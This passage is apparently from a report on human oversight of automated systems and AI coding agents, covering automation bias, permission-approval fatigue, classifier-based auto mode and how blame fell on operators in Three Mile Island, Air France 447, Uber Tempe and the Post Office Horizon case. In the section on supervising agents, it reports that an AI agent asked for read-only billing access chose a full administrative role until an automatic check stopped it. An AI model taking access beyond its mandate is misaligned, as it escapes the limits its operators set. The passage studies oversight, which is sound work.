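Low control is an old problem in industrial plants and cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators with the tasks that they cannot automate. These often include taking over when something unusual goes wrong, which requires more skill than routine work, even though operators now get less practice.

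A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge thought even that was an "impossible task" if the company had brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

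Limited attention also reduces operators' control. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a paper on air traffic controllers, cites a study in which target detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of a monotonous task. Most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, according to *Underload on the Road*, which is about partially automated driving. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash had a monitoring job of this kind. A 15% decline would not by itself excuse an operator who missed an obvious alarm, but it makes occasional misses predictable. Making operators record readings may not help, since Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

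People can also accept a wrong answer when the evidence is in front of them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for further information. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so experience reduced the problem but did not remove it.

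These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they may overstate the harm relative to working unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below an unaided baseline. The paper also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. The engineer's script is an example, because reading it takes much longer than clicking "approve".

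Automation bias is most likely with systems that work well. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system is nearly always right. An investigator who sees only the one case where an operator wrongly trusted the system will miss the hundreds where the same habit saved time and did no harm.

The evidence on loss of skill is more mixed. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one, because unused skills deteriorate. Sánchez reports a colonoscopy study in which doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% when they worked without AI after using it routinely. The study only compared rates before and after AI was introduced, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

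A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI assistance. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before that period and 27.2% after, a difference well within chance. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but they were still learning, which could hide a loss of skill. Each doctor did only 69 to 312 procedures with the AI, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of relying on it for years. On this evidence, an investigator shouldn't assume that an operator had lost skills without testing for it.

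A late handover leaves the operator with less time and less information. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm gets no such preparation. Her figure describes working practice, not an experiment, but research on driving is consistent with her point. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* notes that drivers react slowly when a partially automated car prompts them to resume control. The automation can also delay the handover by compensating for a developing fault, which hides the trend until it is beyond control.

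Bainbridge therefore concluded that if a failure unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If nobody can build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. On her view, relying on an operator to rescue such a process is the designer's mistake.

### Supervising AI agents

A coding agent often works with its user's permissions, so the user may be supervising access that somebody else set up, as may have happened at Amazon. A person can hold excessive permissions for years without using them, but an agent trying to finish a task may find them within hours. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automatic check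 stopped it.

Users also give up control. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. As with any skipped safeguard, how much blame these users deserve if something goes wrong depends on whether the prompts were workable and whether managers tolerated the shortcut.

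Users rarely reject the permission requests that remain. Anthropic reported that they approve 97% of them, up from 93% in earlier company data quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 97% figure doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

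An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% refused after 50 or more prompts. At the 5% rate, 19 out of 20 testers would have approved the command that deleted the retailer's database if it came as late in the session as the engineer's fifty-first request.

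These numbers warrant caution. Anthropic was using them to promote auto mode, in which a classifier reviews commands instead of the user, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth. Even so, the commands were clearly dangerous, and most people approved them at every stage.

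Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It let 116 through, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so a human check on top of the classifier would have added very little. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Claude Code also returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. These precautions may be sensible, but they reproduce Bainbridge's irony, because the person makes fewer routine decisions and is then expected to take over when the classifier keeps blocking actions or a mistake would do the most damage.

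People can also lose control because an agent produces more work than they can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting.

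By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around 50%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra work by approving more without comment. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%.

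Quality did not obviously drop with less human review. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and He and colleagues found no sign of extra bug fixes after AI-written changes. They caution, however, that these measures miss many defects and incidents. Automated review may have caught what people no longer did, or the human reviews may never have caught much. But if a bad change did get through and the company blamed the reviewer, it would have to account for its own target, which had doubled her workload.

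Other data suggest that the decline in review is uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, though it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before any detectable AI use. People may work harder when they do review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

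### Measuring the human share

A reviewer who has the final word on every decision may still have little influence on the results. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to put a number on this. They define the human share of causal responsibility for an outcome Z as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is zero when the outcome is certain, and for a yes-or-no outcome it reaches its maximum of one bit when both answers are equally likely. The Y terms stand for everything the automation contributes: the data it collects, its analysis and the action it selects. The formula gives the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the Y terms are known. A result of 0 means the automation completely determines the outcome, and 1 means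 the outcome is independent of it.

In the simplest case, the automation gives one recommendation, Y, and a person makes the final choice, X. The formula then reduces to H(X | Y) / H(X). Suppose the retailer installs a checker that recommends approving 90% of an agent's commands and rejecting the rest. A human reviewer approves 99% of the commands the checker recommends approving and 20% of those it recommends rejecting.

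Overall, she approves 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 91.1% of commands. The entropy of a 91.1% to 8.9% split is 0.433 bits. Once the checker's recommendation is known, the split is either 99% to 1%, with an entropy of 0.081 bits, or 80% to 20%, with 0.722 bits. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.081 + 0.1 × 0.722 = 0.145 bits. Dividing 0.145 by 0.433 gives a human share of about 0.33, so her own judgement accounts for only a third of the uncertainty about what gets approved, even though she decides every case.

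Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simulated weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. When the automation was more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, the human share fell below 20%, provided that both used the same values for hits and mistakes. The result was the same whether the operator had to authorise each attack or could only veto it, because the model ignores the time available for the decision. In practice, a veto may be of little use if the operator has too little time to decide.

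The measure has a serious weakness as a test of control. It captures how far a reviewer's decisions vary independently of the machine, and that independence can come from expertise or carelessness. A reviewer who tosses a coin for every command scores 1 because her decisions have nothing to do with the checker's recommendations. A reviewer who studies every command and always agrees with an accurate checker scores 0. If a reviewer approves everything, as the engineer did with her sixty commands, there is no uncertainty in her decisions to divide, so the score is undefined.

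Douer and Meyer ruled out the coin-tosser in their weapons example by assuming a rational operator who knows how accurate the automation is. Someone on her fiftieth permission prompt probably doesn't fit that description. The measure also averages over many decisions and assumes a stable pattern, so it cannot establish how much control a person had in one incident. A low score is still a good reason to question a company's claim that a human made the real decisions, but a high score doesn't show that the person had effective control.

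### When people do catch errors

Human oversight can still be useful. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught errors by automated systems, and radiologists have done well with AI in real screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, against 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% less reading to do. The trial does not show how often they overruled the AI when it was wrong, but it shows that a tool that can mislead people may still improve the overall result.

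Users of coding agents may also be replacing one kind of supervision with another. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported that, in an earlier Anthropic study, experienced users let Claude Code work longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often. According to notes on the study by jc-aiwiki, full automatic approval rose from 20% to more than 40% of sessions, and the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%. Interrupting an agent when something looks wrong may be a better use of attention than approving every command, but a user can't interrupt in time to stop a deletion that takes a second.

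People also object when they have something worthwhile to judge. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that the users who click through prompts are willing to read and disagree. Users see a plan before the work starts, and it explains what the agent intends to do, so they have more time and information.

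Several other changes can restore control. Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events, automatic shutdown where it is cheap and simple, and regular practice, on a simulator or by running the process by hand for part of each shift. She also wanted computers to make decisions at a pace and by methods the operator could follow, even if that was less efficient. Sterz and colleagues suggest training people on examples of system errors and having them form their own view before they see the system's output, although users tend to like such systems less. Explanations are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

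The retailer could have given the agent a login that didn't reach the live database. The agent could also have asked the engineer to review one plan instead of sixty commands, though the AI company might have had to make that change. The engineer could do little more than ask for these changes or refuse to use the agent.

Making the engineer answer for her decisions could also help, depending on how it is done. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain themselves may pay closer attention, but warn that overseers who have to file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. If the retailer required a written reason for every refusal and none for an approval, it would give the engineer another reason to click "approve".

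## What did inquiries find in earlier cases where operators were blamed?

Long before AI agents, organisations held operators responsible for automated systems that they could barely control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the resulting blame follows a pattern that protects the technology. Her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, and she expected the same to happen with self-driving cars. Investigators and courts have since examined the Air France crash and a fatal accident involving an Uber test car in much more detail. A public inquiry has also begun to report on the British Post Office, which prosecuted its branch managers on the evidence of a faulty accounting system. The four cases support some parts of her argument better than others.

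### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people misattribute responsibility for an action to someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the metaphor, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. To apply the definition, an investigator can check separately whether the operator had limited control and whether he or she got more of the blame than that control justified.

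Elish writes that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally". A company may knowingly scapegoat an innocent employee, but an employee can also be wrongly blamed without anyone planning it. Her best example is how regulators treat autopilots. For decades, US rules have made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, although the autopilot now does most of the flying. Regulators certify the autopilot as software, which counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it meets that standard when it switches off in a storm, and the pilots then lose control, the only component that can have malfunctioned is the pilot. No certificate covers the interaction between pilot and autopilot, where Elish thinks the main causes of such accidents lie.

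The manufacturer can then keep describing its product as sound. Elish adds that people who cite human error generally mean the operator and leave out the people who designed the system. Like Bainbridge, she objects to relying on people only once the automation has failed.

Elish reconstructs what the operators could see and do in each accident and compares this with the news coverage. She studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and does not claim new findings about the causes of the accidents or address theories of legal liability. But she expects those perceptions to influence official reports and courts, and she worries that people who believe they were at fault will not use their legal rights.

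### Three Mile Island, 1979

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor's own cooling water. The backup supply was blocked because somebody had left its valves closed after a routine test two days earlier. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to release pressure. The valve jammed open, and the reactor's cooling water drained out through it.

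The control room operators faced a mass of alarms and had no instrument that directly showed how much cooling water was left. They had to infer it from the level in a separate tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. They had the authority to override the safety system, but the information they relied on was wrong. More than a third of the core melted, according to Elish, though no deaths have been directly attributed to the accident.

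Early news coverage blamed the operators. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish traces this coverage to press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. Two of these sources had their own conduct to explain. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks without shutting the reactor down, and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. One of the regulator's own officials considered valve maintenance under-regulated. An Associated Press story in May opened with the claim that operators had turned a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned only at the end that the control room was hard to use.

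President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It reported that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish reads this as a contrast between failing people and functioning technology, even though the report also described the underlying problems as systemic. Her reading is a little unfair, because the commission went straight on to criticise the plant's management and the regulator along with the operators, so its "human failures" included those of people outside the control room. It also recommended paying more attention to how people and control systems interact. Even so, the narrower story that blamed the operators lasted. In a 1999 television documentary, the journalist Mike Gray said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not shut off the pumps.

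The regulator fined Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, $155,000. In 1984 the company also pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over how it had tested the reactor for leaks before the accident. Prosecutors did not charge the operators for their decisions that morning, so the blame hurt mainly their reputations.

### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris ran into ice crystals over the Atlantic, which blocked its pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot switched off and the flight computers no longer prevented manoeuvres that could stall the plane. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the wings lost lift. The plane hit the ocean about four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

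Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to do this, and more than a minute into the emergency they were still above 30,000 feet. But the cockpit made it hard to understand what was happening. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. Once the plane's angle became extreme enough, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where they monitored the systems more than they flew by hand.

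France's air accident investigators published their final report in 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders. They concluded that the frozen sensors had started the sequence of events and that the crew's responses had ultimately led to the crash. They also listed feedback from the aircraft's systems and inadequate training among the causes. According to Elish, American headlines concentrated on the pilots. CNN's report, for example, described how the crew lost "cognitive control", and did not mention until its second half that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and was starting to replace the sensors. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) notes that in the criminal case, both companies consistently denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error.

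Two French courts came to opposite conclusions about whether Air France and Airbus were guilty of manslaughter in the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. In April 2023 the first court acquitted both companies but acknowledged their civil liability, according to Bir (2026), in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*. It found acts of imprudence and negligence but no certain causal link to the crash (Estado de Minas, *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio*, 2025). Prosecutors had asked for an acquittal at that trial, but they then appealed and in November 2025 asked for convictions.

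On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. It found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform crews properly, and that Air France had not trained its pilots for such a failure or told them enough about it. The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum.

The two courts agreed that the companies had made mistakes, but disagreed about whether the pilots' actions broke the link between those mistakes and the deaths. The appeal court's presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". If an airline does not train its pilots for a frozen sensor, a bad reaction to one is a foreseeable result, so it would be odd for that reaction to clear the airline. The appeal court did not rule out pilot errors,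 but Madec said the crew had gone as far as their abilities allowed and that "nothing can be held against them".

The investigators counted the crew's responses among the causes, so "solely and entirely" goes further than they did if it is a claim about causes. It is easier to defend as a claim about fault. The pilot who pulled the nose up was one of the causes under the NESS test that Porter and colleagues use, but that doesn't mean he was to blame.

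The convictions are not final. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) reported that both companies would appeal, Airbus to France's highest court. It also quoted Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son in the crash and wanted the executives of the time sent to prison. No executive received a prison sentence, because the case centred on the companies' responsibility.

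### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to monitor the car's systems and take over in an emergency. She could brake or steer at any time.

Within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that "Uber would likely not be at fault" and that she would not rule out charges against the driver, Vasquez. She called this a preliminary view, but she gave it before anyone had published an account of what the software had done. Soon afterwards, television channels and websites showed video from inside the car, in which Vasquez looked down until moments before the impact.

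In a preliminary report two months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. Elish cites the expectation that this braking would have stopped the car in time. In its final report in 2019, the NTSB added that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had not designed the software to allow for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing.

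The NTSB nevertheless gave the driver's conduct as the probable cause. It found that she had failed to watch the road because she was looking at her phone throughout the trip, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it listed were that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers weakly and done nothing to counter their tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of such tests and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk.

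Prosecutors treated the driver and the company differently. In 2019 a county attorney said she saw no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Even motivated people lose attention during monotonous tasks, but looking at a phone during a road test is a choice, so the finding of fault seems right. That finding doesn't explain why Uber depended on one person's attention when the weaknesses of doing so were well known. Google had already redirected its own self-driving project because it concluded it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a driver. Uber also had a camera pointed at its drivers and could have used the footage to check whether they were watching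 the road.

### The Post Office and Horizon, from 1999

In the Post Office case, branch managers called sub-postmasters used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much money a branch should have. If the cash fell short, a sub-postmaster could recount it but could not inspect the software to see whether the calculation was wrong.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu staff knew before the roll-out that bugs could make the Horizon system show losses that were "illusory rather than real". The Post Office still treated the losses as real, held sub-postmasters contractually liable for them, and prosecuted many sub-postmasters. In every prosecution, according to the inquiry, the Post Office or another prosecuting authority asserted or implied that Horizon's data was wholly reliable.

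The Post Office Horizon inquiry put the number of people prosecuted and convicted at about 1,000 (The Independent, 2025). Some 236 people went to prison, according to *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* (City AM). The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, saw a "real possibility" that the scandal had led 13 people to take their own lives.

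The sub-postmasters took many years to overturn the Post Office's account. A group of 555 sued, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing the shortfalls. The law blog obiterj (2025) lists that judgment and a 2024 Act of Parliament on quashing the convictions.

Williams has published only the first of six volumes, which deals with the harm to victims and their compensation but also previews some of his conclusions about blame. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, reports that Williams was satisfied that senior and less senior employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The volume also describes the wrongly accused as victims of "wholly unacceptable behaviour"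 by individuals and by the Post Office and Fujitsu as institutions.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's later volumes are due to set out the evidence about who knew what, and when. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams says he will publish the remaining five volumes together because most are too closely linked to read separately. Before publication, the inquiry is giving the people he criticises a chance to respond.

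In late November 2026, police were focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution, according to Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. They were still preparing the files prosecutors need to decide on charges, and hoped to finish in late 2027 or early 2028 if they could recruit enough investigators. In May, Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* had reported a police warning that a staff shortage could delay this by up to five years. Any trial of people at the Post Office or Fujitsu over the scandal would therefore come many years after sub-postmasters served prison sentences.

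Official accounts no longer blame the sub-postmasters. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* describes the harm as having come "through no fault of their own" and puts compensation at over £1.7 billion for more than 14,000 people. Railton apologised as chair of the Post Office in *We apologise unreservedly*, writing that "lots of people made choices over two decades" that caused serious harm. His statement attributes the harm to human decisions but doesn't identify who made them.

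### Four cases, four kinds of blame

At Three Mile Island, on the Air France flight and in Tempe, the operators did something that contributed to the harm. The sub-postmasters did not, because the losses existed only in Horizon's data. A claim of human error against them therefore fails before anyone asks about duty or knowledge. The Post Office also accused many of them of crimes such as theft, which is much worse than accusing them of carelessness.

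The first three cases differ on fault. The Air France pilots contributed to the crash, but the appeal court did not fault them. Vasquez contributed and was at fault, because she knew her job was to watch the road. The Three Mile Island operators are harder to judge. They were wrong to shut off the pumps, but it was a reasonable response to a tank that appeared full.

Jerome Lederer, a leading figure in aviation safety whom Elish quotes, proposed in 1974 to divide "pilot error" along similar lines, into categories that included errors induced by aircraft design, errors from ignorance and deliberate departures from good practice. The mistakes of the nuclear operators and the Air France pilots fall largely under design and ignorance, while Vasquez's use of a phone falls under deliberate departures.

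In each case, someone with more power than the operator already knew about the hazard or had created it. Managers at Three Mile Island knew about the clogging, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's automatic braking itself. Fujitsu employees knew that Horizon could show losses that had not occurred. An AP investigation found that Airbus had known since at least 2002 about problems with the type of sensor on the Air France plane.

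Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that this is typical of disasters, and that closer examination shows somebody knew the risks and did not act on them, even though people tend to treat disasters as freak events. They also think investigators should generally assume that operators acted in good faith and used their best judgement on the information they had. That is a sensible starting point, though evidence can overturn it, as the phone evidence did in Tempe. The Post Office instead started by assuming that the data was right and the person was lying.

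### How well does Elish's argument hold up?

Elish does not think moral crumple zones appear in every complex system. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician entered commands quickly, a software fault could make the machine deliver a dose while the screen showed that none had been given. The New York Times attributed a fatal dose to a "Computer Mistake" in a headline, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer.

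She uses the contrast to suggest when operators are likely to be blamed. Moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident, but the Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. The Therac-25 technicians could also detect the malfunction only through patients who reported pain. And the Therac-25 failed to do what its designers intended, while the systems at Three Mile Island and on the Air France plane worked roughly as intended.

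Horizon meets none of these conditions. Its faults came to light slowly, its users could not see them, and it did not work as intended. By her reasoning, Fujitsu should have been blamed, as the maker of the Therac-25 was, but the blame fell on sub-postmasters for well over a decade. Publicity eventually helped the sub-postmasters. Police set up their national investigation in May 2024, a few months after a television drama about the scandal caused public anger. The Air France coverage she analyses also fits poorly, because it appeared three years after the crash, when the investigators published their report.

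Who controls the evidence may be a better predictor. The Post Office held the accounting data, investigated the shortfalls and prosecuted people over them, so a sub-postmaster had almost no independent way to challenge its account of them. At Three Mile Island, the early news came largely from the plant's management and its regulator. This hypothesis rests on only a handful of cases, but it would also apply to AI companies, which usually hold the logs of their own incidents.

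Elish chose cases in which operators took the blame, plus one in which they did not. This is a reasonable way to show that a pattern exists and how it works, but it cannot show how common the pattern is. To find that out, a researcher would need a list of accidents compiled without regard to who was blamed, and would have to rate each operator's control separately from the blame. Otherwise, knowing that an operator was blamed might influence the rating. Experiments that vary only the cause of an accident can answer the narrower question of whether observers blame people more than machines for the same mistake.

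Her definition also sets no threshold for "limited" control. Almost anyone who works with an automated system has limited control over it, including people who deserve the blame they get. The Air France pilots had some control because they had several minutes to act, and Vasquez had some because she could brake. To show that someone was a moral crumple zone, one must also show that the blame was out of proportion to their control. The best evidence of this in Tempe is that only Vasquez received a criminal penalty, even though the NTSB had found serious failings at Uber. One can think the overall result was lopsided even if she deserved her probation.

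The cases give mixed support to the claim that blaming operators protects the technology. Horizon supports it most strongly, because the Post Office defended the system's data for years by blaming the people who used it. But Elish herself writes that Three Mile Island profoundly shaped the course of the American nuclear industry, so blaming the operators cannot have protected the industry very well. The Air France crash led to changes in pilot training and in the regulations for airspeed sensors. Where an independent body investigated quickly, blaming the operator seems to have protected the technology only partly or briefly.

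Another criticism is that Elish starts from accidents, so her account leaves out the work operators do to prevent them. When an operator notices a wrong reading and corrects it, there is no news coverage or inquiry. Crews on other Airbus flights had dealt with iced-up sensors before 2009 and landed safely. Kroll and colleagues make a related point about upkeep, which includes following procedures that seem unnecessary. Organisations tend not to value this work or include it in their estimates of risk.

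The omission makes operators look like passive victims, understates what they can do, and makes automation look better than it is. Gray's remark that the plant would have saved itself is based on the one morning when the operators made things worse, and leaves out any other day when their intervention helped. But if other crews could often recover from the same sensor failure, the Air France pilots may have had more control than the metaphor of a crumple zone implies, unless those crews had better training or an easier emergency.

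The same applies to the engineer at the online retailer. Her company knows about the deletion she approved because it took the shop offline. To judge how much it had depended on her, the company would also need to know how many dangerous commands she and her colleagues had refused in the months before, and incident reports normally leave that out.

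## Do observers blame the human too much?

Nobody can observe how the public would have judged the Air France pilots if a machine had made their mistakes, so psychologists use vignettes, short written stories in which they change one detail between groups of readers. In most such experiments on automation, participants blamed the person more than the machine. The gap varies greatly, though, and it is harder to show that the person got more blame than they deserved.

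### Handovers and shared mistakes

Avery reports the largest gap, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*. He asked 30 US residents who were eligible for jury service to read about 16 crashes. In each one, the car's AI told the driver to take over before the crash. Participants rated fault from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"), with 50 for equal fault. The average answer was 12.5, which is 2.5 standard deviations from the midpoint.

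The average stayed below 28 for each of the 16 crashes, however little time or recent practice the driver had. It is unsurprising that participants blamed drivers who had been at the wheel for half an hour or more, but they also blamed those who had only moments. The average changed little when Avery replaced the AI on the scale with its developers (again about 12.5) or the company that created it (15.4). One weakness is that everyone first read that the AI had proven itself in testing and on the road, which may have led them to blame the driver more.

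The gap was much smaller in a courtroom story that Avery gave to 130 other people. An adviser recommended bail of $40,000 for a defendant when $5,000 would have been more usual, and the judge followed the recommendation. The defendant could not pay and spent a long time in jail on charges that came to nothing. Auditors later suspected racial bias. The adviser was an AI for half the participants and a human expert for the other half. On a scale where 0 put all the fault on the judge, the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the expert, a difference of 0.41 standard deviations. The judge had the final say in both versions, so having the final say cannot explain why participants blamed the AI less than a human expert who gave the same advice.

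Avery thinks people look to blame someone capable of doing wrong. His participants rated the moral capacity of the judge at 63 out of 100, the expert at 50 and the AI at 18. They assigned more fault to those with more moral capacity, although the correlation was weak. He contrasts this with Elish's idea that blaming the operator protects the technology, since his participants had no reason to protect anyone's product.

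A low score on a scale that runs from the driver to the AI could mean that participants were harsh on the driver or lenient towards the AI. Awad and Levine (2020) avoided this ambiguity by asking for separate ratings. In their first study, 786 people recruited online read about cars with two drivers, one to drive and one to monitor and correct mistakes. In one story, the first driver failed to avoid a pedestrian, the second failed to step in, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 on blame and on how far that driver had caused the death. The table shows the average of the two ratings, taken from an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018).

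| Who drove and who monitored | Rating of the one driving | Rating of the one monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 74 | 74 |
| Person and machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine and person | 57 | 73 |
| Machine and machine | 68 | 69 |

A person who monitored a driver got almost the same blame rating whether the driver was a machine (73) or another person (74). But a machine that drove got 68 when another machine monitored it and only 57 when a person did. So participants blamed the machine less when a person shared the blame, rather than blaming people more for working with a machine. Lower expectations of machines don't explain this, because participants rated the human and machine drivers as equally competent.

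If this carries over to coding agents, observers would blame the retailer's engineer for approving the deletion about as much as if a colleague had written the command. They would blame the AI company less than if nobody had been there to approve the deletion.

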